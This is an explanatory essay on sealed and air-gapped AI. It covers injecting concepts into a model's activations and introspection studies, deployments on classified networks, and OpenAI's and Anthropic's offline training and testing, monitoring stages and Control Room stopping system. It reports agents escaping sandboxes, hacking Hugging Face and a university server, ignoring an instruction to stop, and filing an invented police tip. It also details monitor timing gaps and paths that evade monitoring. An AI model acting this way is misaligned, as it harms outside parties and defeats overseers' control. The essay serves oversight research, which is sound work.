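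Engineers also use this technique, called steering, to change how a model behaves. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), its effect can vary substantially with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

### Asking Claude about an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tried this on nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1.

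1. A message explains to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
2. The message then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, software adds the vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words at one layer. In control trials it adds nothing.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before naming it.

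The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. If the "yes" comes first, the model has no such text to infer this from.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at strength 2 or 4. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 control trials.

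The type of failure depended on the injection's strength and layer. With weak injections, the model usually denied detecting anything. After one injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. After an injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and stronger injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model first denied detecting a thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and changed its answer.

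Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and whether any large disturbance would have the same effect as a concept vector. Under injection, Opus 4.1 said "yes" no more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and random vectors worked in only 9 of 100 trials, even when scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8. Reversed concept vectors (−v in place of v) were about as noticeable as ordinary ones, but the words the model then named had no obvious pattern. This was an early hint that a model can notice an injection without knowing what is in it.

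In another test, Lindsey injected a vector for a concept such as "bread" while a model read a sentence about something else. When he asked what word it was thinking about, the model often named bread or something related, and it could still repeat the sentence word for word when asked. All nine models did both tasks well above chance, so the vector had not simply replaced the text they were reading.

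Lindsey also tested whether models could change their own activations on request. He told them to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations pointed in the direction of that word's vector:

similarity = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. In the two-number example, the similarity to bread is the second number in the table's last column. In every model, the average similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even when the model was told not to, the similarity often stayed above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the trace had faded by the final layer, so the model could write the sentence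 normally while "aquariums" was active in its middle layers. In principle, a model could hold an answer in those layers for someone to find by reading its activations.

### When a changed model has received a message

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an injection can change a model's account of its own intentions without conveying a message to it. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the replaced reply, the model was more likely to claim that it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it.

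A model counts as addressed only if it detects that something has come from outside its own processing, identifies the content, and answers in a way that depends on what the content means. A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. In the reply about the calm ocean, the model treated the injected concept as its own idea and denied any injection. A random vector occasionally set off a report of a thought, although it had no content to identify. Lindsey's successful trials appear to meet the first two conditions, but naming the concept is a poor test of the third, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has understood anything.

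### Noticing something and knowing what it is

A small model's "yes" when asked about injected thoughts may not be evidence that it detected one. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "yes" as much for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about injected thoughts. They acknowledge that larger models may not have this problem.

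In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a conversation whose first exchange was fixed. They injected a concept vector only while the model was computing the keys and values for that exchange, which are the vectors a model caches for each position. They then removed the concept vector and asked in a second message whether anyone had injected a concept.

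When the prompt gave no further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt included a document about how a model might detect injections, the figures were 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. But the document's content may not be what matters most, because the highest accuracy, 84 per cent where guessing gives 50, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, combined with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about detection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

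The same researchers then injected one of nine concepts and had the Qwen model choose the concept's number from a shuffled list. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Their best prompt gave 1.66 bits, about enough to tell three possibilities apart. The model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". These results support the idea that a model can identify an injected concept, though the researchers took the choices from layer 62 of 64 because the last layers weakened the signal.

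Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that an injection could make a concept more probable without the model recognising that anyone had put it there. Making "death" more probable might also make the model more likely to choose its number from the list. They repeated Lindsey's task with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. At the best layers, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9 per cent of usable replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent, but neither named the right concept more than 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. In 80 trials without an injection, neither reported a thought.

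The models' wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but, at later layers, mentioned the concept much less. They conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual. When a model does produce the right word, it is largely because the injection continues during the reply.

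At some settings, it is doubtful whether Qwen notices an injection at all. At many layers, it was as likely to report that *another* model had received an injection as to report one in itself. At one of the better settings, where its reports about itself stood out from its other answers, it still claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. For each concept, they added 500 trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

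When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had. They detected a fair share of real injections and seldom reported one in ordinary trials, but they also reported injections in many of the obsession trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen mostly chose "no injection". These results suggest that the models respond to anything irregular, including a peculiar prompt. The researchers could not run the test on Claude because its activations are not available outside Anthropic.

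This is a serious objection to calling the reports introspection, but it matters less for communication, because a sealed model could interpret a message correctly without detecting that it arrived through its activations. Lederman and Mahowald's finding is a bigger obstacle, because a model that detects a disturbance and guesses "apple" hasn't identified the message's content.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found further reason to treat noticing an injected concept and naming it as separate processes. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, an injection suppresses internal patterns that would otherwise lead to the answer "no", while largely different machinery in later layers supplies the concept's name. When they removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and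 false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent. So some denials may come from training that taught the model to deny having thoughts at all.

Models can be more accurate when they only have to report where an injection happened. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and took the answer from the first token of the reply. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights gave the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials on average, against 10 per cent for guessing. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts. The Llama model also gave a position in 37 per cent of trials without an injection.

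A model can identify where a vector was injected without understanding what the vector represents, and its activations can contain information about the position even when the model doesn't use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences. OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did so 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in the model's training, the same kind of classifier already scored 98.3 per cent, while the model was still guessing.

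Classifiers could locate strong injections in networks with random, untrained weights when the text contained no question. They were right 31.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent when there was no injection. An untrained network understands nothing, so a trace outsiders can detect is not evidence that a model has received a message.

### Passing internal states from one model to another

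Engineers have a practical reason to send activations between models. Language models working together usually exchange text, which takes time to write and read and leaves out much of what each model has computed. In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three language-model agents debated mathematics problems for two rounds and exchanged internal states between answers.

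1. Software takes each agent's activation at the last token of its answer and joins the three into one long vector.
2. A trained encoder compresses this vector into a set of numbers, which the paper calls latent thoughts, and the software works out which agents share each one.
3. For each agent, another small network turns the relevant numbers into one or more vectors and places them in front of the vectors for the agent's text.
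4. The agent writes its next answer.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 43.6 per cent right by itself and 93.0 per cent with this exchange. Fine-tuning the whole model for debate, the rival method, reached 75.8 per cent. Across five models and two sets of problems, the exchange beat fine-tuning in nine of ten comparisons.

However, the agents still received the question and one another's answers as text. Vectors placed in front of a text can help even when they are the same for every problem, because they adjust how the model works. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from what the other agents had been thinking.

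A better test gives the sender information that the receiver lacks. In *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), two models read different texts, and a small trained adapter translates a summary of what the first has read into keys and values for the second. The paper reports a 23 per cent improvement in exactly correct answers in early experiments, at 8.5 times the speed of communication by text. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also gives two models complementary evidence and writes translated states into the receiver's cache.

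So content can pass between models without anyone putting it into words. But the receiver in these designs also has text of its own. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender's activations go into the receiver's input after the written task. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) writes the probability of the receiver's answer y as

p(y | X, C)

where C is the translated cache and X is the receiver's own input. A sealed model would have only C and whatever its loop had already produced. None of these experiments shows a full question and answer by this route, because the receivers got a task in text and replied in text.

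### Question and answer without a text interface

Operators with a copy of the model could probably manage a complete exchange. *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on the fact that a language model generates each new token from its stored keys and values, without going back to the words that produced them. Copies of the same model can also use one another's caches without translation. An exchange could go like this:

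1. Pause the sealed model's loop and copy its weights, text and cache to another machine.
2. Have the copy read a message after that text, marked as coming from a user, such as "Have you finished the proof? Answer yes or no."
3. Write the keys and values for the message into the sealed machine's memory, after those already there, together with the copy's last activation.
4. Restart the loop, so that the sealed model continues as if someone had typed the message.
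5. Read the reply from memory, either by recovering its tokens or with an activation reader.

If the software is otherwise the same, the sealed model should give every possible reply the same probability as it would after a typed message, apart from rounding errors. It would receive the question as a question, so this would count as addressing it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the procedure on a sealed system, but the result follows from how the cache works. A program may rebuild the cache from saved text when it drops old material, and the message would then disappear unless the operators had added it to that text too.

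The procedure works only if operators can access unencrypted memory and the model understands human language. It also undoes part of the seal, because being able to insert messages at any time gives the machine an input again. An intruder who gained the same access could also talk to the model.

Injecting concept vectors might be the only way to address a system that had developed in a closed simulation and knew no human language. Operators could inject the pattern they had matched to some object in the simulation, but they couldn't explain in words what they meant by it.

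Lindsey and the researchers who followed him worked with models that still had a text input. Their prompts usually described the injection, and always asked a question when the model had to report on itself. A sealed model couldn't receive the description or the question. When Lindsey left out the description and asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Macar and colleagues also got fewer correct detections and more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention injection.

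Operators could explain the arrangement to the model before they cut off its input, as researchers explained the yes/no code to patients before scanning them. An explanation in the starting text would last until the program dropped it to make room for new text. An explanation learned in training would last longer. Rubin and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning improved small models' ability to locate an injection.

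The starting text could set up a way for operators to question the model after the cut without a text interface. For example, it might say, "If oceans come to mind for no reason, think about silver if you have finished the proof, and about rubber if you haven't." Operators could then ask whether the proof is finished by injecting the ocean vector, and look for the silver or rubber vector in the activations that follow. Lindsey's experiment with "aquariums" suggests that a model could hold such an answer without writing it down.

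To check that the ocean vector was working as a question, the operators would reverse the code in half the runs, so that silver meant "not finished". The vector pushes the model in the same direction under either code, so if the answers reversed with the code, the push alone couldn't explain them. They would also need runs without an injection, and runs in which they already knew whether the model had finished. No published experiment seems to have combined these elements.

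An injection's location might make a better code than its content. If a model picked the right one of nine locations 89.6 per cent of the time, as OLMo did, and its errors were spread evenly over the other eight, each injection would carry about 2.4 bits. But OLMo's prompt contained nine numbered sentences and a question about them, and the sealed program would have to supply something similar.

Repeating the question would help with an unreliable model. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, as with Opus 4.1, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because Opus 4.1 failed to detect some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others. Before the input was cut off, the operators would have to ask the model questions to find out which concepts it could detect.

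## Air-gapped AI in use: classified networks and offline training

Organisations that isolate an AI system usually disconnect it from a network but let some people keep using it. They hardly ever remove all its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which proposes six security measures, calls "airgap" an underspecified term. That seems right, because the term doesn't specify who may still use the machine, or whether the people who built the model are among them.

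Government agencies and AI companies isolate models for nearly opposite reasons. An agency that puts a model on a classified network wants to protect its secrets from outsiders, often including the model's developer. A company that trains a model offline wants to protect other people's computers from the model, while keeping its own full access to it.

### Models on classified networks

In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The laboratory runs the model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Scientists with clearance can ask it questions much as ChatGPT's customers do, but OpenAI can't monitor their use remotely.

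With an ordinary chatbot, each request goes to a computer that the developer controls. The developer can log or filter the request, block the user, replace the model with a corrected version or switch the service off. These controls depend on a connection. Once the weights are on a disconnected machine, the customer has operator access, and the developer learns only what the customer reports. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw in o3, it could correct its public service quickly, but someone would have to carry the correction into Los Alamos, and the laboratory would have to agree to install it.

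A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them behind an air gap, because that training is stored in its weights, whereas filters that run as separate programs work only if the customer installs them. The refusals may not last, since whoever holds the weights can retrain the model, as independent groups did with DeepSeek-R1. A contract can forbid retraining, but a developer without logs would have trouble noticing a violation.

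An air gap stops the model from attacking websites, but a wrong or deceptive answer can still do harm once a scientist acts on it, as with Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. The developer's researchers may be the most likely to recognise a fault in the model's reasoning, but they can't see the answer.

Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes an arrangement in which the developer does even less. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments, and NVIDIA makes AI chips and publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. In June 2026 Palantir announced a system that lets US agencies run customised Nemotron models on their own isolated computers and train them on their own data. The agencies own the resulting models, including the weights, and can keep refining them with new data and feedback from daily operations. Palantir's software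 manages deployment, controls who may use which data, enforces the isolation and keeps records for audits.

The companies mention food safety and interstate highways among the possible uses, so the customers are not limited to those in intelligence and weapons work. NVIDIA argues that open models are safer in sensitive work because independent reviewers can find weaknesses and biases that a single organisation might miss. This is a good argument for the model that NVIDIA publishes, but it applies less well to a version that an agency has spent a year retraining on restricted data. Outside reviewers can't examine that version, and their findings about the original may no longer hold. The agency's audit records will help only if it employs people who read them and can recognise a failing model.

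### How much control a developer can keep

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, and tried to keep more control than it has at Los Alamos. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through cloud data centres, which rules out installing them on drones or other equipment in the field. It also said it would run and update its own safety filters, that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff, and that cleared safety researchers would stay involved. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says the agreement excludes mass surveillance of Americans and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

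Anthropic had just lost its place as a supplier over similar terms. Its Claude models were already running on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the company to permit any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law should decide what the armed forces do with software they have bought, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

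In that case the government suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. It said it had no remote off switch, couldn't see what military users typed, and would need approval for any update from both the government and the company that ran the cloud. These limits would reassure a commander, but they also mean that if Claude began to behave dangerously on such a network, its developer couldn't see the problem or stop it.

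As a compromise, the developer can have cleared staff watch the system from inside the boundary, but they may not be free to tell their colleagues what they see. An engineer who notices Claude or GPT giving strange answers about a secret operation could probably report that something was wrong, but might have to leave out details that another researcher would need to find the cause. The developer would also still depend on the customer to let its staff in.

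### What OpenAI disconnected during training

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would train with no internet access, after two incidents involving its own models. In July, agents (models that can take actions with software tools, such as running code or browsing) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's security tests. According to Business Standard, the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment for risky programs. On 20 September, another model, still in training, got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

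Training now involves more than reading stored text. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the model a task, scores its attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks require the model to search the web or run code, so it acts on other computers while its behaviour is still being trained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

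ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the live web with an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages, where models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Agents keep their web browsers and coding environments but may exchange messages only with approved agents. OpenAI says it doesn't need the internet for training or most testing.

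A model in this offline environment is far from sealed. It receives text and tasks, and its actions affect the programs around it and, through the scoring, its own future weights. OpenAI has removed its ability to affect people outside it. For example, the model can fill in an order form on a saved page without anyone receiving an order.

The training computers also needed some connections for the people running them. Business Standard reports that after the July incident, OpenAI reduced the routes through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Engineers use metrics to see how a run is going, such as whether scores are rising. Logs record what programs did, and authentication checks that a user or program has permission to act. Without logs, overseers investigating an alarm would have trouble working out what happened. But a connection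 that carries records out could also leak other information, which is Lampson's confinement problem in its original form.

OpenAI then had teams of agents attack these defences, using its models with the strongest hacking abilities. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading the monitors, but they did find unintended paths out of isolated environments and between them. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and notified the vendors of the faulty software. It has also reserved computing power to run such attacks continuously.

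The claim about hiding from the monitors implies that the boundary's safety depends partly on someone watching it, since an agent that didn't care about being caught might have had more success.

OpenAI intends to keep internet access blocked until it thinks its safeguards can prevent unapproved actions online.

### Anthropic's restriction on testing

Anthropic had announced its own restriction two weeks earlier, on 9 October. It covered internal evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, whereas OpenAI's announcement was mainly about training. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* lists some of the behaviour that prompted the restriction. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a weakness in a script and used it to run commands on the university's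 server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the police system treated the tip as spam.

Anthropic said that these cases had done very little harm and that, as far as it knew, none involved customer data. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also built tools to detect and block such behaviour, which blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tried them. This test was necessary but easy, because the engineers already knew about those cases. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* adds that the company plans to move its internal agents to central, strongly isolated computers and check them more often with safety classifiers, programs that sort behaviour into acceptable and suspicious.

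Operators who move evaluations offline have to rely partly on tests that leave out the situations they most want to know about. Anthropic discovered these habits because its models had real websites to misuse. In a cached copy, the university's tool might not have produced the error, or the server might not have been there to attack. An offline test can include imitation servers with deliberate weaknesses, but only ones its designers have thought of. A model might also recognise the imitation and behave better than it would elsewhere.

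### Monitoring a run and stopping it

OpenAI's approach since August has been to combine isolation with close monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking one component doesn't by itself give a model access to the internet. Suppose that an agent has to get through two barriers and each fails in one attempt in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail in

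0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one attempt in 10,000. This is a big improvement for a person who tries a few times. As Turchin's arithmetic showed, though, a risk of that size adds up over thousands of attempts, and a large training run can involve a great many. The barriers may also share a fault. So OpenAI needs to notice the attempts as well as make each one less likely to succeed.

The monitoring works in stages.

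1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They do a simpler job than activation readers, because they only have to raise a flag.
2. More expensive automated investigators examine the flagged activity. They look at the model's actions, any reasoning available to them and the whole sequence of events, and search for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
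3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system bringing up something worrying. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams with the highest priority.
4. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The stages are needed because there are so many tokens. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in a million, a run of ten billion tokens would produce 10,000 false alarms, too many for people to investigate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its most capable models. From 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of its Astra model with tools, because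 Astra might have had critical hacking abilities.

In the September incident, the monitor detected that the model had reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

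OpenAI has since built a central stopping system called Control Room. OpenAI's post *Control Room* says that the system covers every job in which a model generates output for research. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model has to check with the system before it generates anything. When someone stops a job, the system refuses further requests from it. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own program, which a model might have tampered with.

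The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take full effect because the software stores recent permissions so that it doesn't have to check every time. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent could write 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for a short program, and 900,000 in two and a half hours.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, an alert and the investigation after it could together take an hour, so a faster switch alone would save very little time. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a more important change, a second model that monitors the training of every frontier model and can trigger Control Room to stop a job. This removes the wait for a human decision, but false alarms could interrupt expensive work, and overseers have to trust the monitoring model.

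If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, requests to the models fail until it works again. When the system launched, OpenAI already applied this rule to frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, because a switch of this kind could not stop them.

### Safety cases and the November policy

Besides a system for stopping runs after something has gone wrong, OpenAI has begun to require an argument in advance that a run will be safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.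 According to The Insider, any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. OpenAI includes the results of its large-scale simulated attacks in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can go ahead.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation. Nobody can calculate what a more capable model will try the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear, so a safety case for AI relies heavily on how earlier models behaved and on attacks that people or agents have already thought of.

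On 18 November OpenAI put these measures into one policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models stay in sandboxes with no live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a step that had failed in September.

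The isolation ends once OpenAI's employees start using the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that staff can then give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges the risk rises at this point and relies more on alignment (getting the model to behave as intended), system-level protections and real-time monitoring, with particular attention to data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions.

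This order is reasonable, since a model should have had more safety training by then. But the offline period mainly protects the public from an unfinished model, and does little about a finished one that has learned to behave well while confined. Its value therefore depends on what OpenAI learns about the model before ending the isolation. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the company ends it when it wants to use the model.

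### Would a full air gap be worth the cost?

Some security experts think software barriers are no longer enough. Alspach (2026) interviewed several of them in July for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argued that testing now needs a true air gap because agents will look for weaknesses in one layer after another. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers should definitely consider it. They meant dedicated computers with no physical connection to the internet or to other systems. Both men's firms sell security services, which is a reason for some caution, but the September incident later supported their warning.

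Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that companies could run whole data centres air-gapped. He told Fortune, as UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports, that research teams would practically have to move into data centres in Iowa or elsewhere in the world. He considers this an enormous burden and isn't sure the extra security would justify it for a company that did it alone.

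An OpenAI security engineer, who posts anonymously, has complained about people asking why the company can't just unplug its models. Training runs need access to many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing training environments. With an air gap, they would have to send each new environment in on approved media or through a person on site, and then get each set of results back out.

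The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Sidhu and Scott were discussing testing models with dangerous hacking abilities. Such a test can last a few days, use a fixed set of tasks and involve a small team, so a company could prepare everything in advance and send the team to a disconnected building. Adler and the engineer were describing the whole process of developing a model. Even if they are right about training, I think the most dangerous tests should be run behind a real air gap, at least for models that have already broken out of a sandbox.

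Adler's doubt also depends on one company bearing the expense alone. If every leading developer had to isolate its data centres, all of them would pay for it, but none would fall behind the others for doing so. Cheaper isolation isn't free either. OpenAI says that its August measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and its training stopped for 11 days after the September incident. The expense and delay of an air gap should be compared with these losses and with the harm from the next escape.

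Physical separation would also limit central oversight. Control Room, the central system that watches jobs across the company, can't reach a computer with no connection, so a disconnected site would need its own monitors, its own stopping system and enough experts to run them at night. A small disconnected site with weak oversight could be worse than a connected one with good oversight if the main danger is people inside acting on a model's answers, but it has the advantage if the main danger is a model attacking strangers.

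### Questions to ask about a boundary

Knowing that an AI system is "air-gapped" therefore settles very little without answers to further questions. Those answers are almost opposite for a model handed over to an agency and for OpenAI's offline training.

| Question | Model handed to an agency | OpenAI's offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Who is cut off? | The developer and the public | Websites and other outside systems |
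| Who can read internal states? | Agency staff, if they have the tools | OpenAI's monitors and researchers |
| Who can stop the system? | Agency staff | OpenAI's staff or its monitoring model |
| How do updates enter? | People carry them in and the agency installs them | Researchers change tasks and software as they work |
| Who checks the boundary? | The agency | OpenAI, largely with its own agents |

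A developer might want to give an agency a switch like Control Room, which stops the model whenever permission is missing. If permission had to come from the developer's offices, the model would never start behind an air gap. A controller inside the boundary would work, but the agency would control it. A third design would give the model a licence that expired after, say, 90 days unless the developer's staff brought in a new one. The developer could then withdraw a dangerous model within that period. A military customer would probably refuse because the software might stop when it was needed, which was also the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic.

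Updates have a similar trade-off. Each one may correct a fault, but it could also bring malicious code like Stuxnet across the boundary. An agency that inspects every update for a month will keep out more attacks but run a faulty model for longer. If the agency retrains the model itself, it needs fewer outside updates, but its activation classifiers may no longer match the changed weights, and it might lack the expertise to build new ones.

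Outsiders have little chance of checking the boundary of a classified network, but they have some chance of checking one at an AI company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give four independent organisations access to OpenAI's models in training, monitoring systems, source code and some of its staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and assess whether the existing safeguards would detect it.
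- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

Critics find this access too narrow. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. The company replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

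The objection about employees is practical. An assessor could learn from logs of the September incident that a run continued for two and a half hours after an alert, but would have to ask the staff why they were unsure whether to stop it. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is to attack the network boundary. OpenAI does that with its own models, so the public has to rely on the company's account of how well the boundary holds.
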